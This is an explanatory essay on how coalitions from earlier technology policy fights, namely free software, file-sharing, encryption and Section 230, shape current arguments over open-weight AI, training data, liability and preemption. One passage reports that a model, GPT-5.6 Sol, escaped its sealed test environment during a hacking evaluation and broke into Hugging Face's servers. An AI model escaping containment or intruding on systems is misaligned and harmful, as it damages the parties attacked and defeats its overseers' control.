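# How earlier technology policy fights shape coalitions in AI governance

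## The four earlier fights and what each left behind

In July 2026 Microsoft published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter in which technology companies asked American policymakers not to restrict AI models that anyone can download and run. The signatories began with programmers who shared their code in the 1980s, when most firms kept theirs secret, and wrote that the United States "now faces a similar choice" over AI.

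People in AI policy often borrow from earlier technology disputes, and much of that borrowing draws on four of them: free software, file-sharing, encryption, and online platforms' responsibility for what their users post. A blogger at TechnoLlama jokes that internet regulation is a Groundhog Day in which everyone relives 1997, because each new technology reopens the same arguments.

The letter opens with an analogy, a claim that a new case resembles an old one closely enough for the old one's lesson to apply. The signatories reason that sharing worked for software, so it will work for AI models. They also put forward a frame, a description of what the problem is, who is to blame and what people should do about it. Here the problem is that a few closed providers hold most of the technology, lawmakers would be to blame if they brought in "premature restrictions", and the remedy is public investment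 in computing power and shared data. A reader can accept the frame without the analogy, since someone who worries about a few companies controlling AI may still doubt that a model is much like a program.

A coalition is a set of groups that act together on a policy, whether or not they share reasons. The letter's signatories probably don't all want the same thing. Fortune (2026) counted 25 companies behind it on the day of its release, including the chipmaker Nvidia and the defence software firm Palantir. By 3 August more than 270 organisations had signed, including the Firefox developer Mozilla, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and OpenAI, which keeps its strongest models closed.

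Their disagreement with others is about a file of numbers. A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, starts as a program with billions of adjustable numbers set at random. During training, the program predicts the next fragment of each passage in an enormous quantity of text and compares its prediction with the actual fragment. An algorithm then adjusts every number slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After a vast number of these steps, and further rounds in which people or other programs grade the answers, the numbers settle at values that produce useful text. These numbers, called weights, determine how the model behaves, and nobody writes them by hand.

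Most people use a model as a service. The weights stay on the company's servers, users send questions over the internet, and the company can log or refuse those questions, change the model overnight or close an account. Someone who downloads the weights runs the model on their own machines, can train it further (including to strip out its safeguards), and keeps it whatever the company later decides. A model has open weights if anyone may do this, though its makers often withhold the training data and the code. Distillation copies some of a closed model's abilities without obtaining its weights, by training another model on its outputs. The letter's signatories defend distillation as a normal technique with roots in the open-source tradition, while conceding that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" deserve a legal response.

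### Software freedom

Source code is the text that programmers write and can read, but the machine runs a translated version that people mostly cannot read. In the first decades of computing, nobody had to campaign for access to source code. Manufacturers often shipped it with the machine because customers did much of the programming themselves, as Kelkar recounts in *The open-weight AI movement can learn a lot* (2026). AT&T licensed Unix, the operating system written at its Bell Labs, to universities for between 150 and 800 dollars, and the universities modified it freely.

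By the 1980s almost all software had become proprietary, according to the GNU Project's *Overview of the GNU System*, meaning that its owners forbade users to share or alter it. Richard Stallman, a programmer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, responded on 27 September 1983 with *Initial Announcement*, in which he promised to write a complete Unix-compatible system called GNU and give it away to everyone who could use it. The GNU Manifesto followed in March 1985, and the Free Software Foundation in October of that year. The movement they began holds that users have a right to run, study, change and share programs. "Free" refers to these rights and not to price, which is why Stallman repeats the slogan think of "free speech," not "free beer" in *Why Open Source Misses the Point of Free Software*.

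The GNU General Public License (GPL), first published in 1989, made that principle enforceable. It uses copyright, which usually restricts copying, to protect it. Anyone may copy and modify a GPL program, but whoever distributes a work derived from it must release that work under the same terms. The Free Software Foundation regards this condition as the essence of software freedom. In 1992 Linus Torvalds made Linux free software. Linux was a kernel, the core of an operating system, which was the one major part GNU still lacked.

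Then the movement split over its name. In January 1998 Netscape announced that it would release the source code of its web browser, which was among the most popular. On 3 February a group of developers met in Palo Alto, California, to make use of the publicity, and according to the Open Source Initiative (2006) they settled on "open source", a term that Christine Peterson had suggested. Eric Raymond and Bruce Perens founded the Open Source Initiative later that month to look after the label. The software hardly changed, since the licences were nearly the same, but advocates of open source now argued to businesses, on practical grounds, that it meant better software.

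People who were there disagree about why the term "open source" was introduced. Peterson, in *How I coined the term 'open source'*, maintains that the problem with "free software" was confusion over price, not its political connotations. Stallman thinks the leaders of open source chose to keep quiet about ethics so that they could sell the software to companies. The Initiative's history is closer to Stallman's account, since it contrasts the new label with a "philosophically- and politically-focused" old one.

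Microsoft opposed both camps. In June 2001 its chief executive, Steve Ballmer, called Linux "a cancer" and told the Chicago Sun-Times that anyone who used open-source software had to open the rest of their software too. A reporter at The Register pointed out in *Ballmer* that the GPL covers only works derived from the GPL program. Other executives, including Bill Gates, criticised the licence rather than Linux, as Directions on Microsoft (2001) noted at the time. No court or legislature settled the dispute. Companies found that they could build businesses on shared code, and in May 2020 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told an MIT audience that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" (The Register, 2020).

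The practical argument won, and the ethical one survived as a minority position with a very successful licence. The Free Software Foundation still campaigns to make proprietary software obsolete. The Open Source Initiative has moved into AI, and in *We Must Open the Frontier* (September 2026) it backed calls for more open American models. The July letter blurs some of this history. It praises the "open-source software pioneers" of the 1980s, but nobody coined that name for software until a decade later. Those pioneers also opposed software companies, whereas the letter's signatories are companies addressing a government.

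### File-sharing

This fight started over Sony's Betamax home video recorder. Universal City Studios and Walt Disney Productions sued Sony, arguing that it was liable because its customers used the machine to copy television broadcasts, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Sony Corp. of Am. v. Universal City Studios, Inc*. Lawyers call this contributory liability, or responsibility for helping or encouraging someone else's copyright infringement.

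The studios lost *Sony Corporation of America v. Universal City Studios, Inc.* in the U.S. Supreme Court on 17 January 1984, by five votes to four, and the ruling still governs the field. The Court held that recording a programme at home to watch later was fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Judges decide whether the doctrine applies by weighing the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the user copied, and the effect on the work's market. The Court also held that a company may sell a copying device so long as the device is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses", a phrase people in technology companies have quoted ever since.

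The internet made copying much cheaper, and Congress passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 in response. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) describes the bargain between copyright owners, who feared mass copying, and internet companies, which feared ruinous lawsuits. The Act gave online services "safe harbours" from liability for their users' copying if they had a policy for cutting off repeat infringers. To qualify, services that host users' material must also take it down when a copyright owner sends notice. The same Act made it illegal to break the digital locks that publishers put on films, music and software. Free software activists had a stake in this ban, and the Free Software Foundation later started a campaign against such locks.

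Napster, which appeared in 1999, let people search for music files on one another's computers and download them. Record companies sued within months. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *A&M Records, Inc. v. Napster, Inc.*, Napster's lawyers argued that users were sampling songs before buying, fetching music they already owned, or receiving recordings whose owners allowed it. In February 2001 a federal appeals court rejected the fair use defence, and Napster shut down that July. Successors such as Grokster tried to avoid the same fate by doing without a central server, but in 2005 the Supreme Court held Grokster liable because it had taken "active steps" to encourage infringement, such as marketing its software to Napster's users.

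Read together, the two Supreme Court rulings separate neutral products from products whose makers design or promote them for infringement, which is how Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability in Cox* (2026) puts it. (In March 2026 the Court applied that line to an internet provider, Cox Communications.)

Copyright owners had won in court, but people kept sharing files, so the film and music industries asked Congress for stronger tools. The Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA) and its Senate counterpart, the PROTECT IP Act (PIPA), both introduced in 2011, would have let the government and copyright owners cut foreign piracy sites off from American payment firms and advertisers. The bills also aimed to block access to the sites. On 18 January 2012 the English Wikipedia and Reddit blacked out their sites in protest, Google covered its logo with a black bar, and millions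 of people signed petitions or contacted Congress. Within two days the lawmakers in charge of the bills had shelved both.

Because of that week, many activists believe that internet users can beat a well-funded lobby. The slogan of the time, "don't break the internet", remained in use long afterwards. An older one, "information wants to be free", dates from 1984, when the writer Stewart Brand said it at the first Hackers Conference, where Stallman first publicly declared that all software should be free. Brand also said that information wants to be expensive, but fewer people remember that half of the remark. The fight also left behind the Betamax rule, the safe harbours, and Creative Commons, which was founded in 2001 and writes standard licences for authors who want others to reuse their work.

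### Encryption

Until the 1970s, encryption was almost entirely a government activity. According to *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), that changed when computers created a commercial need for secure communication and academics invented public-key cryptography. Public-key cryptography gives each person two keys. Anyone can use the public key to lock a message, but only the holder of the private key can open it, so strangers can exchange secrets without first meeting to agree on a password.

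Officials at the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications for the United States, tried unsuccessfully to stop the National Science Foundation from funding cryptography research. They also warned an engineering society that a symposium on the subject would breach arms-export rules, and the press portrayed them as bullies. In 1979 the agency changed course and began talking to universities in public, which led for a while to agreement that some limited review of research was legitimate.

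The agreement eroded over the next two decades. The government classed strong encryption as a munition and put it under export controls, which require official permission to send goods, software or knowledge to foreigners. Companies could export only products with weak encryption or with key escrow, in which a spare key is kept for authorised requests. Meanwhile banks, hospitals and online shops came to need strong encryption every day.

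Two episodes made the dispute famous. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released Pretty Good Privacy, or PGP, a free program that gave ordinary people strong encryption for their email. Copies soon spread around the world. Federal investigators examined for three years whether Zimmermann had illegally exported a munition, and closed the case in January 1996 without charges. By then, supporters had printed the program's source code as a book, because the rules allowed anyone to mail a book overseas. The second episode began in April 1993, when the Clinton administration announced the Clipper Chip, a device for scrambling telephone calls. Two federal agencies would each hold half of a spare key for use in lawful wiretaps. Hardly anyone bought it. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could defeat the spare-key feature while keeping the encryption, and the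 program ended within a few years.

The government's side included the intelligence agencies and the FBI, which feared losing the ability to listen in on criminals and hostile states. Cryptographers, civil liberties groups and the software industry opposed them. The activists worried about privacy, and the companies worried about losing foreign sales. The argument that changed policy was mostly economic and practical. In 1996 a National Academies committee concluded that wider use of cryptography would do more good than harm. Meanwhile, civil liberties lawyers were winning rulings that encryption source code can be speech under the First Amendment, and activists drew the slogan "code is speech" from those rulings. In January 2000 the government let companies export most commercial encryption after a one-time review.

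Vermeer calls the episode a cautionary tale, and there is fairly good evidence of the harm it did. The controls probably slowed the spread of strong encryption, but people with a serious reason to want it still got it. There is some evidence that American firms lost sales to foreign competitors. Weak "export-grade" codes stayed in technical standards long after the rules ended, and security researchers were still tracing vulnerabilities to them in 2015 and 2023. The government also lost trust, which is harder to measure, but it kept asking for access. In 2016 the FBI obtained a court order telling Apple to help unlock a dead gunman's iPhone, then dropped the matter when it found another way in. Campaigners call these disputes the crypto wars and treat each new request as part of the same fight.

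### Platforms

In 1991 a federal court held that the online service CompuServe was not liable for a defamatory item on one of its forums, because the company did not review what appeared there. Four years later a New York court held that a rival, Prodigy, could be liable as a publisher for an anonymous message accusing a brokerage of fraud, because Prodigy removed offensive posts. Together, the rulings suggested that the safest policy for an online service was not to review posts at all.

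Two members of Congress, the Republican Christopher Cox and the Democrat Ron Wyden, wrote Section 230 to remove that incentive. It became law in February 1996 as part of the Communications Decency Act. It bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what others post, and it protects services that remove material in good faith. It also overrides conflicting state laws, which is called preemption. Section 230 does not cover copyright, so online services needed the safe harbours of 1998. The rest of the Decency Act aimed to keep indecent material away from children. Civil liberties groups sued, and the Supreme Court struck down the act's main provisions in 1997, but Section 230 remained in force.

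For about fifteen years the arrangement had few powerful enemies. Companies could host millions of strangers' posts without checking each one, and free-expression advocates liked the result. The blogger at TechnoLlama, a self-described former true believer in the internet as a force for good, dates the turn to around 2013 and blames online harassment, conspiracy theories and the politics that followed. Others would pick 2016, because of arguments over disinformation in the American election, or March 2018, when newspapers revealed that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested the data of tens of millions of Facebook users. In April 2018 Congress made its first significant exception to Section 230, for services that facilitate sex trafficking.

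By 2020, Joe Biden had called for the repeal of Section 230 and Donald Trump had signed an executive order to narrow it. Democrats mostly complained that platforms left up too much harmful material, while Republicans mostly complained that platforms took down too much conservative speech. The parties' shared hostility to the law has so far not been enough to produce a replacement.

The European Union did pass a law, the Digital Services Act, which entered into force in November 2022 and has applied in full since February 2024. Platforms keep their protection from liability for posts they do not know to be illegal, but they must give users a way to report illegal content and give reasons when they remove something. Services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess the risks they create each year and undergo independent audits. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide annual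 turnover.

American critics meanwhile found a way around Section 230 through product liability law, which holds manufacturers responsible for harm caused by defective products. In 2021 a federal appeals court let parents sue Snap, the company behind Snapchat, over a feature that displayed a user's speed, after three young men died in a high-speed car crash. The parents' claim concerned the app's design, so it did not require treating Snap as a publisher. Lawyers for families who blame social media for harm to their children have since used the same theory, and others are now trying it against chatbot makers.

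Some groups took part in several of these fights and carried arguments from one to the next. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group founded in 1990, backed one of the lawsuits behind "code is speech", joined the challenge to the Decency Act, defended a file-sharing company alongside Grokster and campaigned against SOPA. Its opponents were first intelligence agencies, then campaigners against indecency online, then record labels. In AI policy, the old allies and arguments have spread across several separate questions.

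| Fight | Winning argument | Surviving coalition | AI question it now feeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software freedom | Shared code makes better and cheaper software | Free Software Foundation and Open Source Initiative, plus companies that once opposed them, such as Microsoft | Should governments leave developers free to publish weights? |
| File-sharing | A tool with substantial lawful uses is legal unless its maker promotes infringement | Internet companies, digital rights groups and Creative Commons, facing record labels and film studios | May developers train on copyrighted work without permission? |
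| Encryption | Controls weaken everyone's security, and determined users get strong encryption anyway | Cryptographers, civil liberties groups and software firms | Can a government control the export of weights, or are they speech? |
| Platforms | In 1996: a service that moderates should not have to answer for its users' posts. The rival view, that companies must answer for their designs, has gained ground since | Technology trade groups and free-expression advocates, facing parents' groups, state attorneys general and EU regulators | Is a chatbot's developer a host of other people's words or the maker of a product? |

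## The case for treating AI as the same fight again

Many veterans of those fights think the old answers still hold. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and Mozilla are among them, along with the technology-policy blog Techdirt, a free-market think tank called the R Street Institute, and Coin Center, which works on cryptocurrency policy. None of them sets out the whole case in one place, but their essays add up to roughly this:

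1. Digital goods spread whatever the law says.
2. Legal limits therefore bind law-abiding people first.
3. Concentrated control over a general-purpose tool is itself a danger.
4. Rules that lawmakers write in fear outlast the fear.

People who treat AI as the same fight again conclude that governments should punish those who do harm with AI and mostly leave the tools alone. Their argument still holds if one premise fails. For example, someone who thinks a government could contain AI might still fear the power the government would need to do so.

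### What the earlier fights are supposed to prove

Digital goods have spread despite attempts to control them before. PGP crossed borders despite export rules, and file-sharing outlived Napster. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* (2026) provides the newest evidence. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that had found hundreds of vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser and decades-old flaws in the OpenBSD operating system and the FFmpeg video tool. It could also chain several weaknesses into one attack without human help. Anthropic gave access only to a small group of organisations, to give defenders a head start. Within weeks two security firms, Vidoc and Aisle, got comparable results on the same code by running older open-weight models in parallel. Aisle likened its method to "a thousand adequate detectives searching everywhere". The Japanese developer Sakana AI then reported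 that a system coordinating models in a similar way had matched Mythos.

R Street Institute concludes that a company can restrict access to a model but not to a capability. PGP doesn't fully support that claim, because it spread when people copied a file. Nobody copied Mythos, and other firms reached similar results by other means. For AI, the claim therefore depends partly on how fast rivals catch up, which takes time and money that copying doesn't. Vidoc and Aisle were also searching code in which Anthropic had already reported flaws, which is probably easier than searching without that information.

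Coin Center's *America Should Out-Open China* (Van Valkenburgh, Agrawal and Pieper, 2026) uses the Clipper Chip to argue that limits bind the law-abiding first. Criminals and hostile states were never going to choose a device with a spare key for the government when strong encryption without one was already spreading, so the chip could only have weakened people who trusted it. The paper describes safety rules that bind defenders and not attackers as "friendly fire".

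In Coin Center's modern example, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol escaped its sealed-off environment during a test of its hacking ability and broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. When Hugging Face's staff investigated, the commercial models they tried first refused to process the attack commands. The staff finished the job with GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own machines, so the stolen credentials never had to leave the company. This is a good argument for having open models available. But Coin Center points to no law that required the refusals, so the episode is stronger evidence against blunt safeguards than against regulation. It is also a weak argument for leaving developers alone, since the model that broke in came from a leading developer.

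Van Valkenburgh and Pieper (2026) make a related point about ordinary programs in *Software is Speech*. If a government banned the machine-readable version of a program but allowed the source code, anyone with a little skill could convert the source code into the banned version in seconds, and everybody else would go without the program. They compare this to protecting religious speech only in Latin.

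Mozilla argues from its own history that concentrated control is dangerous. Twenty-five years ago Microsoft's Internet Explorer had 95% of the browser market, so one company decided how most people experienced the web. According to Mozilla's *Owners, not renters* (January 2026), Firefox cut that share to 55% in a few years, and the web then became faster and more open. Mozilla expects AI systems to become the next intermediary, filtering information and negotiating for people, and fears that their owners could change the terms at any time.

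R Street and Coin Center worry more about the state. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic could not reliably screen users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, as Hoefer (2026) explains in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*. The models stayed off for 18 days. This is probably the camp's best example, because one government's order shut down a tool that people in other countries relied on. Van Valkenburgh and colleagues admit that open tools will help criminals as well as dissidents, but they consider concentrated power more dangerous than "a handful of criminal syndicates".

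EFF (2026) lists false alarms about earlier technologies. Film companies compared the video recorder to the Boston Strangler. The composer John Philip Sousa predicted in 1906 that the player piano and the gramophone would destroy composition. Portrait painters feared the camera, but it revived portraiture and led to photojournalism. These cases show that the fears were wrong, but they don't show that rules based on fear last, since the Supreme Court refused to make one in the video recorder case.

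The ban on breaking digital locks, a product of the 1998 alarm over mass copying, is better evidence. EFF notes that companies have used it to threaten hobbyists who wanted their own games and devices to work better. Lexmark used it against rivals in the printer-ink business, and Microsoft tried something similar with Xbox memory cards. The weak "export-grade" encryption that lingered in technical standards fits the pattern too. Other measures prompted by alarm, such as the Clipper Chip and the main provisions of the Decency Act, did not last long. The rules that last seem to be those that some business finds useful or that engineers forget to remove.

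### What follows for AI

Writing about cryptocurrency software, Van Valkenburgh and Pieper distinguish developers who only publish software from those who act for users, for instance by holding their money. They argue that requiring a license of developers who only publish is a prior restraint, meaning a block on speech before anyone has spoken, and American courts almost never allow those. A publisher who misrepresents what the software does can still be sued for fraud. Applied to AI, this reasoning would let anyone publish model weights without first asking the government, while regulators could still oversee a service that acts on its users' behalf.

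EFF's version came six days after the Commerce order. Noble and McSherry (2026), in *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory*, declare that code "is still speech". Restrictions on AI models, they argue, raise the same constitutional concerns as the encryption export controls that EFF fought in the 1990s. They also object that the order made no sense as security policy. Rivals were already closing the gap with Mythos, yet the government left comparable models under a voluntary scheme that encourages companies to submit models for cybersecurity testing 30 days before release. Noble and McSherry suspect that the order may have been a punishment, because the Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use the models for autonomous weapons or for spying on Americans. (Courts have since disagreed about that label. Herbert Smith Freehills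 Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) describes an August ruling against one version of it and a September ruling in favour of another.)

EFF also accepts in the statement that AI models "raise new questions" and that their real cybersecurity risks "may ultimately justify limited regulations". Such rules would have to respond to real-world risk, treat developers even-handedly, and burden them no more than protecting the public requires. Much of the statement's argument rests on the unequal treatment of one company, and that objection would still apply if a court held that weights are not speech. EFF was also defending the public's access to closed models that Anthropic runs as a service. Applying "code is speech" to that access would take the principle some way beyond the 1990s rulings, which protected programmers who wanted to publish their code.

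On training data, EFF argues that nobody should need a "permission slip" to read a webpage, with or without software, an argument reprinted in Techdirt's *AI And Copyright* (2025). Developers could then train on copyrighted work without a licence. EFF calls a licensing duty "pro-monopoly regulation" because it would keep out new developers and would probably do little for underpaid artists, who have less bargaining power than their publishers. EFF sees the predicted flood of machine-made works as a repeat of the player piano scare. Its argument relies on the dangers of concentration and panic, and hardly at all on the claim that technology spreads regardless.

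The liability argument is modeled on Section 230. California now requires chatbot providers that engage in mental-health conversations at all to have a protocol against producing suicidal ideation, and a provider may be liable when someone later links a conversation to harm. Techdirt's *More Liability Will Make AI Chatbots Worse At Preventing Suicide* (May 2026) predicts that providers will protect themselves by reciting a crisis-line number or ending the conversation. Distressed users would then go somewhere with less oversight, as they did when social networks hid posts about suicide. Techdirt compares this to the Prodigy ruling, because a company that tries to help takes on more legal risk than one that refuses to engage. It calls for a targeted liability shield for chatbot makers that offer mental-health support, an idea it takes from the law professor Jess Miers and her student Ray Yeh.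 In one study they cite, 13% of 12- to 21-year-olds had asked a chatbot for mental-health advice, and more than 92% of those called it helpful. Those ratings don't show that the advice was safe, and Techdirt offers no figures on what Californians did after the law passed.

### Where the allies part company

These advocates all fear concentrated power, but they disagree about who has it. EFF and Mozilla focus mainly on large companies. EFF asks for "effective antitrust enforcement", and in 2024 Mozilla and the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, urged governments to use competition policy before a few technology giants dominate AI. Surman (2026), in *Mozilla President*, praises governments that favour open source in their own purchasing.

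Coin Center and R Street mostly see concentration as something governments cause. Coin Center says that creating regulatory uncertainty to put people off open models would be "incumbent protectionism", and that AI companies whose profits suffer should find a better business model. Thierer (2025), an R Street fellow who testified at a House hearing called *AI at a Crossroads*, suggests that the antitrust agencies might investigate state AI laws with anti-competitive effects.

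The same division appears over preemption. Thierer told the subcommittee that Congress had let digital technology be "born free" in the 1990s and should now displace state rules on the most advanced models and the laboratories that build them. EFF wrote to Congress opposing preemption of stronger state laws, arguing that a broad moratorium would favour "a few, deep-pocketed companies looking to set their own rules". EFF also defends Section 230, which overrides conflicting state laws. EFF can consistently support one national rule and oppose another, but the disagreement between these admirers of the 1990s suggests that the decade's example doesn't settle much on its own.

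Mozilla disagrees with EFF over training data. It says that for a decade people assumed anyone could scrape the web without asking, and that this norm is ending "not a moment too soon". It is building a marketplace for licensed data. On liability, EFF's *Generative AI and Section 230* (2026) limits the law's protection to cases where an AI tool merely aggregates what others have published. A company whose tool fabricates harmful content would not be protected, and courts should decide the mixed cases. Thierer wants broader protection, warning in R Street Institute's *Google's AI answers could come back to bite it* that lawsuits could decimate small and open-source developers unless Congress extends Section 230 to AI tools.

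### What would count against them

R Street comes closest to naming a test. It says policymakers should ask whether restricting one provider controls a capability or only decides who can use it easily. R Street would be wrong if people without access to a restricted model couldn't get the same abilities another way.

The evidence on how far open models trail closed ones is mixed. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the average lag at about four months. R Street reports that GLM 5.2 performed about as well as the leading American models at finding vulnerabilities. In August, however, The Decoder reported that a newer Chinese open model, Kimi K3, trailed leading Western models by a wide margin on cybersecurity tests. A restriction therefore probably delays access to comparable capabilities by some months. R Street judges Anthropic's perimeter by whether it held, but the perimeter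 was meant to give defenders a head start, and it can do that even if it fails after a few weeks.

EFF's conditions seem easier to meet. Noble and McSherry opposed the June order partly because they saw nothing "so uniquely dangerous" about Mythos. Most of their objections would no longer apply if a model had a serious offensive ability that no rival could soon match and a clear rule covered every developer. Techdirt's prediction would be wrong if distressed people in California kept using chatbots under the new law and fared better. Mozilla believes openness wins only when it becomes the better deal, and in its developer survey, open models reached production 12 points less often than closed ones. Mozilla blames poor tools rather than weak models. If the tools improve and the gap remains, the comparison with Firefox will look much weaker.

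Coin Center's position is the hardest to refute because Coin Center already concedes in its essay that criminals will benefit, so no particular crime counts against it. But the position does depend on the size of the harm. A tool that let a few people do as much damage as a government would undermine the essay's comparison between concentrated power and criminal syndicates, and Coin Center doesn't consider that case.

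## The case that the last fights were lost and must not be repeated

Techdirt and Thierer consider Section 230 a success that Congress should extend to AI. Many others regret the law. They argue that lawmakers shielded internet companies from lawsuits while the industry was young, and that the companies then grew too powerful for anyone to remove the shield. They say families and artists were harmed as a result, and that Congress may be about to give AI companies the same protection.

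The people who hold this view agree on little else. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI regulation, and the Institute for Family Studies, a research group that promotes marriage and family life, led a letter asking the Senate not to preempt state AI laws broadly. Common Sense Media, which rates films and apps for parents, was among the 28 signatories. *A Trojan Horse in Congress*, from the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, called a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected in 2025, "Another Section 230 in the Making". The sponsors of the Sunset Section 230 Act, which would end the 1996 law, include the Republicans Josh Hawley and Lindsey Graham and the Democrats Dick Durbin and Amy Klobuchar, according to *Florida Senator Supports Bill to Sunset Section 230 Immunity* (Institute for Family Studies, 2026).

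Some of these groups start from the harm. Concerned Women for America, in *History Doesn't Repeat, But It Often Rhymes*, cites the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who notes that teenage depression, anxiety and self-harm doubled or tripled as smartphones and social media spread after 2010. The timing alone can't show how much of the rise social media caused. The legal argument doesn't require that proof, because it is for letting injured people take the question to court.

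### How Section 230 went wrong, according to Carson

Brad Carson, a former congressman who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, made that legal argument to the Senate Commerce Committee on 18 March 2026, at a hearing on the law's thirtieth anniversary. The Institute for Family Studies republished his testimony as an essay.

In *Learning From Section 230*, Carson considers the law's protection for good-faith moderation very reasonable because it reversed the Prodigy ruling. He objects to the immunity the law gives platforms for what users post.

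He gives two accounts of what happened next and doesn't choose between them. In the first, Congress was at fault because it set the rules for user posts before anyone had properly considered the questions. Judges could have worked out those rules case by case, as harms appeared.

In the second account, the courts made the mistake. American law had long distinguished publishers, which are liable for everything they print, from distributors such as bookshops, which are liable only if they know about particular material and fail to act. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that Section 230 had abolished this distinction online, so a company could knowingly leave up a harmful post and still win a lawsuit over it. According to Carson, later courts extended the protection to recommendation algorithms, product design and business decisions unrelated to hosting posts.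 Graw Leary (2025), a law professor, told another Senate committee much the same. She blames industry lawyers for turning a limited immunity meant to protect children into a nearly absolute one.

Carson argues that families were left without a remedy. He describes parents who could not get into court after predators victimised their children, and others whose teenager harmed herself for years while algorithms selected what she saw. At the same hearing, Matthew Bergman, a lawyer who sues social media companies, introduced three bereaved families. One mother had lost her 11-year-old daughter to suicide after sexual predators reached the girl online. Bergman said the companies had tried to use Section 230 to have each family's suit dismissed (Lima-Strong, 2026, *Transcript*).

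Carson then explains why nobody fixed the problem. He calls Section 230 a "meta-law", a law that decides who will govern an industry but not how. When it passed in 1996, only 16% of Americans had internet access and Google did not exist. The law barred so many suits that judges never developed rules for platforms, and it overrode state law, so states could not try rules of their own. By the time the harm was obvious, changing the law required a consensus that Congress could not reach.

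Carson thinks a pause on state AI laws would repeat this, and faster. It would remove state negligence and consumer protection law without a federal standard to replace them, so victims would have nowhere to sue and judges would have no cases to learn from. He would accept preemption if Congress replaced the state laws with something else. He suggests agency standards that can change with the technology, independent audits, and compulsory insurance priced according to what a system can do.

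The essay's argument is weakest where it moves from Section 230 to a pause. Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996, bars lawsuits directly. A bill that displaced only statutes written for AI would leave ordinary negligence suits alone, so it would protect the industry much less. Carson says the proposals so far amount to immunity, so his comparison depends on how each bill is worded.

### The authors' version

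Writers and publishers also regret the safe harbour bargain of 1998. Unlike Section 230, it required services to act against infringement in return for protection.

The Authors Guild's *The Supreme Court Ruled Against Copyright Owners in Cox v. Sony* (2026) describes how the bargain failed. Cox, an internet provider, received thousands of notices identifying subscribers who repeatedly pirated books, music and films. By the Guild's account, it kept those customers because their subscriptions were too valuable to lose. A jury found Cox liable and an appeals court agreed. In March 2026 the Supreme Court reversed, holding that a provider is liable only if it intended its service to be used for infringement, and that knowing about the infringement is not enough. The Guild points out that authors cannot sue millions of downloaders around the world, so a rule that excuses the provider leaves them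 with almost nobody to sue.

The Guild sees AI companies behaving the same way. *Big Tech's Disregard for Authors* complains that the largest and most profitable developers refuse to license books although the cost would be negligible for them. One speaker quoted in Publishers Weekly's *Publishers Prepare for Battle with Big Tech Over AI* said that AI companies want to bring the cost of content down to zero, following the business model of earlier technology firms, and hope to win favourable rulings as Google did.

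Some evidence supports the claim that the 1998 rules became entrenched. According to the copyright scholar Samuelson (2025), copyright owners have failed to get the safe harbours revised, even though the Copyright Office strongly criticised the courts' reading of them in 2020. But lax enforcement explains only part of the authors' losses. Even after the rulings against Napster and Grokster, file-sharers, including Cox's customers, kept using BitTorrent, a system for swapping files directly.

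### Why the defenders read it differently

Daphne Keller, a former Google lawyer who now studies platform regulation at Stanford, testified alongside Carson. In *Statement of Daphne Keller* (2026), she argues that without Section 230, a service that moderated content would risk liability for whatever its moderators missed, so it would either delete everything risky or stop moderating.

Keller's evidence comes from copyright, which Section 230 doesn't cover. Copyright owners have kept the video site Vimeo in court for well over a decade over whether its moderators had seen infringing clips and left them up. Another video site, Veoh, faced nearly the same copyright claims as YouTube and won on nearly the same grounds, but it went bankrupt, while YouTube survived more than $100 million in legal fees. Keller suspects that large companies offer to accept changes to their immunity because they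 know they can afford the consequences and their smaller rivals can't.

Keller also thinks that notice-based liability, which is roughly what distributor law would bring back, leads companies to delete too much. Europeans can ask search engines to drop pages about them. Google reports that these requests targeted 7.8 million pages and that nearly half of the requests were legally invalid.

The Authors Guild complains that companies ignore valid notices, and Keller complains that they obey invalid ones. Both are probably right, because some companies lose more than others by complying. Cox would have lost a paying customer each time it acted on a notice, whereas a site that deletes one user's post loses almost nothing.

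Both camps at the hearing also said the original purpose of Section 230 supported their side. Bergman said Congress wanted to empower parents and that the courts had forgotten it. Keller said Congress wanted companies to moderate without fear, which they now do on an enormous scale. Both readings fit the intent of the law's drafters, who hoped that moderation would protect children. The article *Interpreting the Ambiguities of Section 230* attributes the confusion to errors by Congress, the lower courts and the Supreme Court, which left a simple-sounding statute deeply ambiguous. Senators also draw opposite lessons from the law. Brian Schatz, the senior Democrat present, said it was "not one of the 10 Commandments", while Ted Cruz, who once called for total repeal, said at the hearing that repeal would lead to more censorship.

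### What the lawsuits show

The most careful study of the early litigation is Ardia's *Free Speech Savior or Shield for Scoundrels* (2010). He searched two legal databases and a collection of threats against online publishers for every ruling on a Section 230 defence from February 1996 to September 2009. He was left with 184 decisions after discarding 77 that mentioned the law only in passing.

Courts found that Section 230 barred at least one claim in about 60% of the decisions. Counting dismissals on other grounds, defendants got rid of 76% of the completed cases, but winning took time. Rulings that applied Section 230 came an average of 279 days after the complaint when judges made them before the parties exchanged evidence, and 521 days when judges waited until afterwards.

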